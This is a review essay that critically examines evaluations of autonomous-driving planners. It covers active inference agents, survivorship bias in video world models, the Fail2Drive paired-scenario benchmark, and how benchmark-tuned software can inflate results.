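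Injection helped most when the imagined moves most closely resembled the pedestrian's behaviour. Raising the injected share from zero to 30% cut the collision rate from 21.7% to 7.5% with the pedestrian who turns back and from 6.7% to 0.8% with the one who stops. With the one who rushes, the same increase cut the rate only from 19.2% to 15.0%, but an injected share of 80% cut it to 1.7%. The agent avoided every collision with the other two kinds of pedestrian even without injection, so those cases don't test whether imagined moves help with behaviour they don't resemble.

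This overlap can't explain most of the agent's lead. Even without injection, the agent collided in 9.5% of runs overall, about a third of the rate for reinforcement learning.

The reset relies on a less obvious match. The simulated pedestrians wait until the car is close enough to set them off, so an empty road before then carries no information about whether someone is there, and the reset gives the right answer. If people instead stepped out at times unrelated to the car, seeing nobody would be evidence that nobody is there. The belief that someone is there should then fall as the car approaches, and the reset would keep it too high. The simulated and imagined pedestrians are also both restricted to crossing at right angles to the lane.

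Engineers should give a planner good assumptions about pedestrians, and it is sensible to expect sudden stops and surges. But when the test matches those assumptions, success is weak evidence that the agent would cope with a hazard its designers hadn't thought of. A harder test would include a pedestrian who runs along the lane towards the car, or a second child who follows the first. Chen and colleagues could have kept those cases out of the design and tuning, then tested the finished agent on them.

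### Weak rivals

The reactive agent was easy to beat. It collided in 82.2% of runs, compared with 75.0% for the active inference agent that started out certain that nobody was there. In the example Chen and colleagues show, that active inference agent did not try to slow down. One possible explanation is that late braking sometimes leaves a car in the pedestrian's path when it would otherwise have got past.

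The rule-based agent is a more sensible baseline, but Chen and colleagues report only one version of it and don't state its speed near the bus. Most of its collisions involved the two kinds of pedestrian who rush. A lower speed might have prevented many of them, though passing would have taken longer. For the active inference agent, the paper reports seven combinations of initial belief and injected share, all tested on the same five behaviours. However, the researchers didn't choose the safest combination for their main comparison. With an injected share of 80%, the agent collided in only 2.3% of runs.

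The comparison with reinforcement learning is the hardest to interpret. The reinforcement learning agent passed in 4.2 seconds, about two-thirds of the time taken by the active inference agent that detected no reason to slow down. It must have driven much faster, and it followed nearly the same path regardless of when the pedestrian appeared. Perhaps its reward favoured speed more than the active inference agent's preferences did, or perhaps it hadn't trained long enough to find a more careful policy. The paper doesn't report the reward, the amount of training or any tuning. If the two agents had different goals, those goals partly explain the difference in collisions.

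Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited set of baselines and idealised simulations, and that their method does not absolutely guarantee safety. They plan to compare it with more advanced methods that model how road users interact, and to test it on a real vehicle. They have released the code for the agent, the simulator and all the baselines, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons fairly easily.

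### Studies of overtaking and lane-keeping

Two other research groups report that active inference helps a car adapt, but their experiments test much less than their papers' titles and abstracts suggest.

In *Modeling Autonomous Vehicle Responses to Novel Observations*, Nozari, Krayani and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on recordings of one small self-driving vehicle overtaking another on a university campus. They grouped the vehicles' relative positions and speeds into 24 typical configurations and noted which action the overtaking vehicle took in each. In a familiar configuration, the agent copies that action.

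In the "abnormal" case, a second vehicle in the next lane prevents the agent from overtaking. Most drivers would consider this ordinary traffic. The agent measures its distance to the vehicle ahead and slows to no more than that vehicle's speed. It then adds the new configurations and actions to its tables, and overtakes once the lane is clear.

So in the abnormal case the agent follows a distance rule and doesn't compare plans by expected free energy. The published results consist of example paths and a chart of free energy over 1,000 or 2,000 training episodes. Free energy here measures the mismatch between what the agent predicted and what it observed. It fell during training, so the agent's predictions improved, but this doesn't show that the agent drove more safely, because a car that always stays behind another is also easy to predict. Nozari and colleagues report no collision rates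 and no comparison with another method.

Delavari, Moore and colleagues (2024) do include a rival in *Towards Human-Like Driving*, but their agent only steers. It drives at a constant speed in the CARLA driving simulator, on roads without other moving traffic. A neural network predicts how the road ahead will look after each of 20 steering commands. The agent picks the command whose predicted image is most similar to a "preference" image, which shows the road from the correct position in the lane.

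The comparison model was a network that imitates recorded steering. This network and the active inference agent both learned from driving in one simulated town, where each completed 11 of 12 test runs. In a new town, the active inference agent completed all 12 runs and the imitation network completed one. In another new town, the agent completed all 12 and the network completed 8.

The evidence for better generalisation is weaker than it looks because the agents received different information. The active inference agent saw a greyscale image of the road surface alone, isolated using the simulator's own labels, so buildings, trees and weather couldn't confuse it. The imitator apparently received ordinary colour images. The researchers also chose new preference images for the active inference agent in each new town, including one for each lane in the multi-lane town, and gave the imitator no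 equivalent help. Either difference could explain much of the result.

Delavari and colleagues state that their agent couldn't handle scenes with other moving objects because they hadn't trained it to. They therefore tested it on only one task from a standard benchmark, driving straight. It succeeded in 96% of attempts in one town and 92% in another, while the best earlier method scored 100% in both.

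A follow-up, *Perceptual Motor Learning with Active Inference Framework for Robust Lateral Control* (2025), reports largely the same figures and clarifies the method. Delavari and colleagues kept only the goal-seeking part of expected free energy, dropping the information-seeking part because the predictive network had finished learning before the tests began. The resulting controller predicts the result of each action and picks the action whose result best matches a target. Its success supports prediction as a way to steer, but engineers could describe the same controller without mentioning active inference.

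### Changing only the objective

A fair test of active inference compares it with a planner that has the same belief about hidden pedestrians but maximizes only reward. Such a planner can still choose to look behind a bus, even though looking earns no reward in itself. Wei (2024) explains why in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent can't observe the whole state of the world.) A planner that takes account of what it will learn already values information, because information leads to better decisions later.

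Suppose a car estimates a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind a bus. Passing at speed carries a penalty of 100 if a pedestrian is there and nothing otherwise, so the average penalty is 20. Crawling past carries a penalty of 10 either way. Edging sideways first adds a penalty of 0.3 and reveals whether a pedestrian is there. (For simplicity, assume that nothing else reveals this in time.) The car can then pass at speed if the way is clear and crawl if it isn't, for an average penalty of 0.3 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.3. A reward-seeking planner that accounts for what it will learn therefore edges sideways.

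A simpler planner doesn't account for what it would learn by looking. It plans to crawl past either way, so looking scores 10.3 and not looking scores 10. Lower scores are better, so it doesn't look. Expected free energy adds a bonus for information to this kind of planning. The bonus for resolving a 20% belief is 0.50, which lowers the score for looking to 9.8, so the agent looks.

The bonus is only an approximation. If edging sideways cost 1 instead of 0.3, looking would score 10.5 and the agent would crawl past instead. The planner that anticipates learning would still look, because its expected cost would be 3. Wei proves a limit on how far a planner using expected free energy can fall short of the best possible reward-seeking planner, and shows that the information bonus narrows the gap. Wei also warns that the bonus can distract an agent from its task by making it collect information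 for its own sake.

Four versions of the agent would separate these effects:

| Planner | Believes that a pedestrian may be hidden | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Yes | Preferences plus a bonus for information |
| Preference-only | Yes | Preferences |
| Learning-aware | Yes | Preferences, allowing for what it will learn |
| Reactive | No | Preferences |

The preference-only planner is easy to build. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) points out that removing the information terms from expected free energy leaves expected utility, the standard objective in economics and reinforcement learning. Both planners can also use the same preferences, because Wei shows that an active inference agent's log preferences can serve directly as rewards.

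If the preference-only planner has as few collisions as the active inference agent, the belief explains the improvement. If the active inference agent does better than the preference-only planner but no better than the learning-aware one, then information matters, but ordinary reward-seeking can use it too. Active inference would have a practical advantage if it beat both within the same computing time. This is possible because the information bonus takes less computation than allowing for everything the car might learn.

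Chen and colleagues haven't published a version of their agent without the bonus. A hidden pedestrian is a good case for comparing the agent with and without it, because the car can learn more by moving to a better position. Schumann and colleagues expected epistemic value to matter little in the conflicts they simulated, where the driver had few ways to learn more.

All four planners should receive the same sensor data, and the three that have a belief should start with the same one. The reset and the injected moves should be on for all three or off for all three. The planners should also have equal computing time, not just equal numbers of candidate plans, because a planner that skips the information calculation can use the time it saves to search further. Chen and colleagues' agent needs about 18 milliseconds per planning step on a graphics card. With five times as many particles and four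 times as many plans, it needs 89 milliseconds, which still fits within the simulator's 100-millisecond steps, so there is time to give every planner a generous search.

The planners, a rule-based agent and a reinforcement learner trained on the same reward should also get the same number of tuning attempts. The final scores should come from pedestrian behaviours that were not used in tuning and don't resemble the injected moves. Even 600 runs are less varied than they sound if they use only five behaviours.

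This comparison wouldn't test de Vries's broader claim that one process could handle perception, control and learning. Chen and colleagues' agent doesn't learn from experience, so testing that claim would require an agent that does, and conditions that change while it drives.

Finally, some buses should have nobody behind them. If a pedestrian ran out in 20% of passes, then on Chen and colleagues' figures the active inference agent would have about 1 collision per 100 passes with an initial belief of 0.8 and about 6 with a belief of 0.2. We can't tell from their data how much time each version would lose at the 80 buses with nobody behind them, or how often it would brake hard enough to endanger the car behind.

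## World models that expect safe endings

In the bus simulations, researchers manually set the agent's estimate of how likely a hidden pedestrian was. A world model gets its expectations from recorded driving, which almost always ends safely. It may therefore learn that dangerous situations resolve themselves.

The best evidence for this comes from *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The researchers gave two existing world models the view from a car half a second before a real accident, and the models predicted the collision only about a tenth of the time. A model the researchers had trained partly on accident videos predicted it in 86% of cases. It also chose better between two possible plans, although the tests of this were quite limited.

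### Choosing a plan by its predicted future

A planner can use a world model much as an active inference agent uses its internal model. The world model generates a short video of what would follow from each candidate path, and the planner scores the videos and takes the path with the highest score. The Wisconsin researchers use this score:

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. S, a safety gate, equals 1 if nobody comes within half a metre of the car during the four-second video. Otherwise it equals t/8, where t is the number of seconds until somebody does, so a collision after one second cuts the score to an eighth of what it would have been. T measures how long the car keeps at least a metre from other road users, P measures progress and C measures comfort.

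The progress term, P, depends on the traffic. The world model first generates a future in which the car continues as before. If that future looks dangerous, P rewards slowing down instead of moving forward. A world model that overlooks a danger can therefore score continuing too high and braking too low.

In one test, a pedestrian dummy was crossing in front of a van. The table shows the scores based on the retrained model and on Vista, one of the two existing models:

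| Plan | Retrained model | Vista |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.065 | 0.752 |
| Brake | 0.979 | 0.588 |

The scoring rule was the same in both cases, but with Vista's videos the planner chose to drive on towards the dummy.

### How recorded driving hides danger

Survivorship bias is the mistake of learning only from the cases that passed some filter. Driving datasets can lead to this mistake because crashes are rare. The datasets do contain risky moments, but the drivers nearly always reacted in time, so the recorded danger nearly always ends safely.

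Suppose 1,000 recordings begin with a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. In 900 of them the pedestrian stops and the driver carries on. In the other 100 the pedestrian steps out, and the driver notices and brakes. A model trained to predict the rest of each recording from its first frame has 900 examples of a car carrying on, none of which ends in a collision. It will predict that carrying on is safe, even though a car that always carried on would endanger a pedestrian 10% of the time.

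*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an action-coverage gap. A world model's predictions are reliable only for actions that drivers took in similar situations, but a planner can use the model to evaluate any action.

### Half a second before impact

The researchers built their "neutral" world model on Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. They trained it on ordinary driving from nuScenes and on dashcam accident videos from MM-AU, with crashes making up 41% of the training samples. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, because an important pedestrian may fill only a few pixels.

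They then took 100 accidents the model had not trained on. Each model received a single frame and the path the car then took, but nothing about how anyone else would move. The researchers started the predictions at four points between 2 seconds and half a second before impact. Both existing models, Vista and GEM, did poorly at all four, so the difficulty of predicting far ahead can't fully explain their poor results.

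To check for the opposite error, the researchers also ran the models on 50 safe clips from the same dashcam collection and 100 from nuScenes. People judged whether each generated video showed a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

| Model | Collisions predicted half a second before a real one | Collisions invented in safe dashcam clips | Collisions invented in nuScenes clips |
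|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% at most |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% at most |
| Neutral model | 86% | 8% | 1% at most |

The collisions disappeared in several ways. Most often, the car in the video left the path the researchers had specified, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing or the whole scene froze. These two kinds of failure accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both Vista and GEM. Less often, the other road user changed course or vanished. When a van crossed in front of the car, Vista made the van disappear and GEM brought the car to a halt. When the car was about to run into the one ahead, Vista made the two move at the same speed and GEM made the car ahead accelerate away.

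#### Is this optimism or poor control?

A model that ignores the specified path predicts the outcome of the wrong action. When the path has the car continuing, the model shows what happens if the car brakes. The researchers attribute this to survivorship bias, but Vista also follows instructions badly in ordinary traffic. Oefinger and colleagues gave it 400 nuScenes clips with a specified manoeuvre for each, such as curving left or stopping. Vista's videos showed the right manoeuvre 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona, a newer world model, and 12.5% for guessing. Both models were poor at starting and at stopping, the manoeuvre a planner most needs to assess in an emergency.

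So some of the missing collisions may have nothing to do with optimism. The researchers sorted only the accident videos by type of failure. Sorting the safe clips too would let them see whether Vista departs from the specified path more often when a crash is coming.

#### How far to trust the 86%

The neutral model had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of clips from the same collection as the test accidents. It could have learned that grainy dashcam footage tends to end in a crash. The 8% figure is good evidence against this, since a model that relied on the look of the footage would have predicted many more collisions in the safe clips.

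A second possible shortcut is harder to rule out. The clips last about four seconds, so when a prediction starts half a second before impact, most of the path the model receives comes from after the crash. A car that hits something often stops abruptly or gets knocked sideways. The neutral model had seen many such paths in training and could have learned that they mean a collision. Replacing the part of each path after the impact with ordinary driving would show how much this shortcut helped the model.

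The rate of invented collisions is also uncertain. With 50 clips, 8% is four collisions and 2% is one, and the neutral model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. More importantly, these clips show routine driving before anything had gone wrong, so they don't test whether the model can distinguish a crash from a near miss. A planner needs that distinction to avoid braking for every close pass.

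### Choosing between two plans

The researchers next tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They selected 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners, ExploreVLA or AutoVLA, produced a plan that scored above 0.9 and the other produced one that scored below 0.2. Each planner had the better plan in half of the scenes. Using Vista's videos to choose between the plans gave an average score of 0.637, and using the neutral model's videos gave 0.783. Always picking the better plan would have given 0.959.

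By a rough calculation, Vista led to the better plan in about 60% of the scenes and the neutral model in about 80%, compared with 50% by chance. This is the most convincing result in the study because neither shortcut could have helped. The neutral model had not trained on NAVSIM, and the candidate paths did not come from crashes. However, the study used scenes chosen to have one clearly good plan and one clearly bad one, and planners often have to choose between plans much closer in quality.

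The study also includes six trials with a real van in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. The researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle and sometimes in snow. From each trial they chose five frames before the dummy started to cross and five while the van was responding. For each frame, they used the world model to help choose between continuing and braking, and counted the choice as correct if it matched what the human driver had done.

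| Stage | Correct with Vista | Correct with the neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy crosses | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| While the van responds | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

All three of the neutral model's errors came in the last frame before the dummy moved, when it favoured braking slightly too early. Vista's errors were much worse, because it favoured driving on towards a pedestrian in the road.

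These results show that the neutral model's predictions carry over to a new camera and a new place, but they are weaker evidence about driving, because a person drove the van throughout, at about 2 to 4 metres per second, and the model only evaluated selected frames afterwards. The 60 frames come from six similar crossings, so they are far from 60 independent tests. A rule that brakes for any pedestrian in the van's path might have done just as well. The model also takes 23 seconds to generate one video, so comparing two plans takes about 46 seconds.

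### More plans and rarer outcomes

Most planners consider far more than two plans. The collision avoidance model of Schumann and colleagues, for instance, tries 1,000 plans each time it looks for a new one. This makes errors in the world model more dangerous, because a single bad plan that looks good can lead the planner to choose badly.

Suppose that ten plans would end in a collision and the world model misses each collision with a probability of 14%, as the neutral model did in the accident scenes. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten plans looks safe is 1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 78%. If that plan is also the fastest, the planner will choose it. A model that detects the danger in one plan will probably detect it in similar plans, so the true figure should be lower, but a test with two plans can't show by how much.

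*SAFER*, whose planner also searches through many plans, tries to fix this by training the world model on failures. Its developers let half-trained drivers make mistakes in a simulator until the consequences played out, and an expert driving program labelled what the car should have done at each step. A separate part of the model learned from the recorded crashes to estimate the probability of a collision, and the planner subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from each plan's score. The developers also trained this part not to raise its estimate when the car brakes harder. That is usually sensible, but it could make the model underestimate the danger of braking in front of a car that is following closely.

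In the CARLA simulator, *SAFER* completed 95% of its routes on average, the most of any method in the comparison. This is encouraging, but the simulator gave the planner an accurate overhead map of the traffic, so it did not have to recognise hazards in camera images. The Wisconsin study found that the existing models failed at that task.

Even an unbiased world model can miss a danger if it generates only one future per plan. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) ran its world model twice with the same first image and path for the car, changing only the random seed. One video ended in a collision and the other did not. Both can be reasonable predictions when the outcome is uncertain. If a plan has a 10% chance of ending in a collision, a single video will miss it 90% of the time. Generating twenty videos would reduce this to 12%, but would take nearly eight minutes at the neutral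 model's speed.

### Measuring missed and invented dangers

A test of a world model should count false alarms as well as missed dangers, because false alarms matter in prediction as they do in braking.

The safe clips also need to resemble the dangerous ones. In a good pair, a car might approach a crossing cyclist at a similar speed in both clips, but hit the cyclist in one and narrowly miss in the other. If a model predicts a collision in both, it has learned to recognise danger but not to predict the outcome. Testers should generate several videos from each clip and check that collisions appear about as often as they should.

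Image-quality scores did not reveal the huge difference in predicted collisions. On ordinary driving, the neutral model's videos scored about as well as Vista's and GEM's or better. Oefinger and colleagues found that a model with better image quality can even be worse at following a specified path. Vista's videos looked more like real footage than Epona's, but Vista drifted half a lane's width from the path, on average, in about half the time. They argue that good image quality alone should never count as evidence that a world model can be used to evaluate a driving system.

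Average accuracy can also mislead. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched 12,016 valid starting conditions for ones that make a world model fail badly in a simulated pushing task. With 64 attempts per search, random sampling found a severe failure in 11% of searches, while their targeted method succeeded in 55%. The selected failures recurred when the researchers reran them with new random seeds. Driving may differ from pushing a block, but it has far more possible starting conditions, so a random sample of clips could easily miss a reproducible failure.

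Ma and colleagues suggest related measures of decisions, such as how often a system accepts an unsafe action and how often it waits unnecessarily. They add that comparisons should give each model the same information and computing budget. The Wisconsin study did give each model the same information, but Vista and GEM also differ from the neutral model in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos.

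### When the world model provides the test

When a world model is the simulator for testing driving software, the same bias makes the tests too easy. If the software pulls out in front of another car, the simulator may make that car yield, slow down or disappear, and the manoeuvre then counts as safe. Software that trains in such a simulator could learn to rely on the simulator to prevent collisions.

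Suppose a reckless planner would really crash in 40 of 100 test scenes and a careful one in 10. The table shows how the comparison changes under the error rates that the Wisconsin researchers measured on dashcam clips. This is only an illustration, because a longer simulation would have different error rates.

| Planner | Real collisions | Collisions with Vista's error rates | Collisions with the neutral model's error rates |
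|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 40 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Careful | 10 | 2.7 | 15.8 |

With Vista's error rates, the two planners look almost equally safe, and the reckless one would probably score higher on progress. With the neutral model's error rates, most of the difference remains, but the careful planner looks about 60% more dangerous than it is. Invented collisions distort the results most for good planners, because those planners have few real collisions.

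One remedy is to specify what the other road users do, which the neutral model allows. When the researchers specified a new path for a vehicle, it moved sideways in the video about 96% as far as they had asked, and pedestrians moved 84% as far. But a vehicle on a fixed path can't react to the car under test. In *BirdDreams*, Seo and colleagues instead try to make the reactions more realistic by having their model generate a simple overhead map alongside the video. Twenty-five people compared its videos with those from a model that generated only video. They preferred the other vehicles' behaviour in the *BirdDreams* videos 57% of the time and in the video-only model's 24% of the time. They saw impossible motion, such as vehicles vanishing or sliding, in 9% of comparisons for *BirdDreams* and 27% for the other model.

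Seo and colleagues told participants that a crash can be a realistic outcome. This was sensible, because people might otherwise have preferred videos with safe endings. But the participants judged whether the traffic looked right, and nobody checked whether collisions happened as often as on real roads.

#### Replaying a drive with a different action

Simulators can also replay a recorded drive to predict what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested this with 186 cases in CARLA, where they could find the right answer by running the same events twice. In a typical case, a car emerged from a side street during the recorded drive, and the researchers asked what the camera would have shown if the test car had accelerated.

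Each answer scored from 0, if the video matched a run without the event, to 1, if it matched the true outcome. Vista averaged 0.38 and DrivingWorld, another world model, averaged 0.31. The emerging car was often missing from the video, which would make accelerating look safe.

This can be explained without optimism, because the models received only the part of the recording before the car appeared and had no information that it would. When Zhang and colleagues copied later camera footage into the new view, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. This shows that a replay needs evidence from the whole recording. The test doesn't show how well a model predicts reactions, because it covers only one second, during which the other vehicles follow fixed paths.

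#### The Waymo World Model

Waymo's simulator for rare events lets engineers control the driving, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. It produces camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser pulses. It can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo's simulator can replay a drive to test whether the car "could have safely driven more confidently instead of yielding". A simulator biased towards safe endings would be especially misleading here, because it would tend to make the bolder choice look safe. Waymo doesn't explain how it keeps the original hazard in these replays. Engineers might be able to put the hazard back with the simulator's layout controls, but they would then also have to decide how the other driver reacts to the bolder manoeuvre.

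It isn't clear how much survivorship bias the Waymo World Model has. Its base model, Genie 3, was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, which may include many crashes. These could even bias the model toward predicting crashes, since people are more likely to share footage of a crash than of an uneventful trip. Waymo then trained the model further for driving, which might have shifted its predictions back toward safe endings.

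Waymo's announcement includes example videos but gives no figures for missed or invented collisions, and the company does not appear to have published a validation of the model. According to EVMagz, early internal tests at the British company Wayve suggest that results in its simulator, GAIA-3, match real-world driving more closely, but the report gives no numbers either.

Waymo is well placed to supply this evidence. Its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously by February 2026, so the company should have recordings of many real collisions and near misses. It could start the simulator a second or two before each one, keep the car on its original path up to the moment of impact or closest approach, and publish how often the simulated outcome matched the real one.

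## Matched tests that isolate the unexpected element

A driving model that crashes on a route with a strange obstacle might have crashed there anyway because of a tight bend or heavy traffic. A paired test checks for this by running the same route twice with the same traffic, changing only the unexpected element. The difference between the two results measures the effect of that element.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applied this design to seven learned driving models. Their success rate fell by 22.8% on average when something unfamiliar appeared. None of the seven is an active inference agent or plans with a world model, so the results don't show whether such models cope better, but the benchmark is a good starting point for testing this.

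### How the pairs work

Fail2Drive consists of 200 short routes, averaging 219 metres, in the CARLA simulator. They form 100 pairs. One route in each pair uses CARLA's standard situations, which the models may have met in training. The other has the same location and traffic settings but adds or alters something, using one of 17 new classes of scenario. The classes fall into four groups:

| Group | Example | Correct response | Average fall for the four strongest models |
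|---|---|---|---|
| Distractions | Roadworks in the opposite lane | Drive on normally | 4% |
| Unfamiliar sights that require steering | A car parked at an odd angle | Steer around it | 33.6% |
| Unfamiliar sights that require slowing | A deer crossing instead of a pedestrian | Brake | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Both lanes blocked | Stop and wait | 53.6% |

The falls in the table are in a combined score. Each model gets a driving score D out of 100, which reflects how much of the route it completed and what infractions it committed, and a success rate S. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

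combined score = 2DS / (D + S)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a good driving score can't make up for a poor success rate. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each model with three random seeds and averaged the results. They report each fall as a percentage of the familiar score. For example, the success rate of SimLingo, a model that combines camera images with language, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% of the familiar score.

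| Model | Combined score, familiar routes | Combined score, changed routes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

PlanT 2.0 was the best of the learned models on familiar routes, but it fell below TransFuser++ on changed routes. This happened even though PlanT has the big advantage of getting every object's exact position from the simulator, while TransFuser++ has to work from a camera and lidar. The gap of 2.7 points over 100 routes could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that PlanT lost its lead than that TransFuser++ drives better in unfamiliar situations.

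Newer models score higher but still do worse on changed routes than on familiar ones. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists BridgeDrive at 93.3 on familiar routes and 78.3 on changed ones. TFv6 leads another recent model, BevAD, by 91.7 to 85.3 on familiar routes, but a ranking based on those scores would not show that the two perform nearly the same on changed routes, at 74.8 and 74.9.

### Blocked roads and painted walls

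In one class of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until they disappear. PlanT's combined score fell by 69.5%, although its input included the objects' exact positions. Of the four strongest models, TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but it didn't stop reliably either. In one run it detected a vehicle in its way and still planned to continue at full speed.

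In another class, a wall stands across the road, usually printed with a life-size photograph of a road. All four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to zero. SimLingo followed the road in the picture and identified a car in it. TransFuser++ also failed to react, although its lidar measures distance and so detects the photograph as a flat surface.

Few drivers will ever meet a painted wall, so this result is weak evidence about risk on real roads, but it is better evidence about what the models learned. They seem to recognise particular objects from CARLA instead of checking whether the space ahead is free. The roadworks scenarios support this. TransFuser++ dropped from 33 to zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign, and PlanT dropped from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the sign. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, had already moved,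 added and removed single objects in that planner's input, and the results suggested it was too sensitive to cones. The driving tests confirmed this. However, the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, or about six per class, so a result for one arrangement of cones rests on very few routes.

Forecasting wouldn't obviously help with a wall or a hay bale, because neither moves. It is more relevant when another vehicle takes the car's right of way at a junction. In CARLA's standard version of this scenario, that vehicle is always an emergency vehicle. When an ordinary car took the right of way instead, SimLingo and PlanT collided noticeably more often, apparently because they had learned that only emergency vehicles break this rule. A predictive model that had learned a similar pattern might forecast that an oncoming car will stay in its lane even after the car has started to leave it.

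#### What the familiar route contains

A pair isolates unfamiliarity only if both routes pose a similar problem. The animal scenarios do this well, since something crosses the road in both versions and only its appearance changes. In the blocked-road and wall scenarios, however, the familiar version contains no hazard, so the changed route adds a hazard and makes it unfamiliar at the same time. A model that couldn't stop for any hazard, familiar or not, would also perform worse on the changed route.

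The same problem affects every class in the unfamiliar-behaviour group. The familiar route leaves out whatever makes the new behaviour necessary, such as a pedestrian crossing beside roadworks. The 53.6% fall therefore reflects both difficulty and novelty, so comparing it with the 7.2% fall for unfamiliar sights can't show that unfamiliar behaviour is seven times harder.

Testing three versions of each route would help separate the difficulty of a situation from its unfamiliarity. For pedestrians walking along the lane, one version would have an empty lane, another a slow cyclist of the kind the models were trained on, and another the pedestrians. The drop in score from the empty lane to the cyclist would measure the difficulty of following something slow, and any further drop with the pedestrians would more likely come from unfamiliarity. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7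 in this class, with a collision in 87% of cases, but without the cyclist version it is unclear how much of the fall came from each cause.

### A small fall can mean a weak model

A small drop in driving score on changed routes doesn't show that a model is robust if it already drove poorly on familiar ones. TCP, the weakest of the seven models, scored 24.7 on familiar routes and 24.5 on changed ones. Its 0.8% drop was less than half the rule-based expert's 1.7%, but TCP had already failed on most familiar routes, so the changes could cause few new failures.

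Percentage changes are also unstable when the starting score is low. On unfamiliar sights that require steering, UniAD's score rose only from about 7 to 13, but this counts as an 84% improvement.

A useful report gives the score on the changed routes as well as the drop from the familiar ones. It also counts how many routes went from success to failure and how many went the other way. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 of 100 familiar routes and 60 of the changed versions. It may have lost 20 routes and gained none. Or it may have lost 35 and gained 15, in which case much of the difference between individual runs is probably luck. Running the familiar version twice with different seeds shows how often the result changes without the unexpected element.

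### Checking that a scenario can be solved

A model's failure on a changed route is informative only if the route can be completed. Gerstenecker and colleagues checked this with an expert program that drives by hand-written rules and receives exact information from the simulator. It completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them are passable.

The expert's original program didn't cover all the new scenarios, so the researchers extended it until it did. By the time of the test, it already had rules for situations such as a blocked road, so its small fall is not evidence that rules cope well with the unexpected. Testing whether its rules generalise would require scenarios that its programmers hadn't seen.

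The check also doesn't show whether a car could solve the scenario with its own sensors. The expert has data on the wall behind the photograph, while a camera may show nothing unusual until the car is close. For a moving hazard, the result also depends on whether the expert is given the hazard's future motion. A program given the information that an oncoming car will keep going can swerve early and appear very skilled, as the collision avoidance model without random variation did. A fair check would use one program that is given the whole future, to find out whether any escape exists, and another that is given only the present, to find out whether a driver could reasonably have chosen that escape.

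### Why whole families should stay hidden

Fail2Drive's rules forbid training or fine-tuning on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects. But Gerstenecker and colleagues have published all three, and developers can improve a system's benchmark results without training it.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, provide unusually clear figures on how much this can matter. Their software surrounds an existing driving model with hand-designed skills, such as passing an obstacle or merging. They kept the weights of every neural network fixed, but had coding agents revise the rest of the software using records of its drives. They measured success on Fail2Drive before and after using the benchmark for these revisions:

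| Driving model | Alone | With the software, before revision on Fail2Drive | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64% | 82% | 89% |
| SimLingo | 67% | 80% | 92% |

The middle column is the best estimate of how the system handles scenarios its developers haven't worked on. The last column is 7 to 12 points higher.

Some of that extra improvement is real. The same changes raised AutoMoT's driving score from 44 to 52 and SimLingo's from 39 to 47 on Longest6, a set of longer routes that the researchers never used for revision. The researchers also set aside 132 of Fail2Drive's 200 routes during development, and AutoMoT's success rate on those was 69% alone and 95% with the final software.

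However, they set aside individual routes rather than whole classes of scenario, so the road on a hidden route could be blocked in much the same way as on a route the coding agents had studied. They also pooled familiar and changed routes when dividing them, so one route in a pair could be in the development set and the other in the test set. A stricter split would keep pairs together and hide whole classes of scenario, for instance by developing on blocked roads and roadworks, then testing on pedestrians and animals.

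### Earlier tests with an oncoming car

Fail2Drive has no scenario in which an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, but other tests do. In the head-on scenarios of *NeuroNCAP* (2024), the oncoming car has already drifted into the tested car's lane, and a collision is about four seconds away. Braking can make the collision less severe but can't prevent it, so the tested car has to steer to avoid it.

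In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated version of a University of Michigan test track. They ran 51 cases in which an oncoming car left its lane, each three times. Autoware collided in 109 of the 153 runs, even though the simulator gave it the exact positions of other vehicles.

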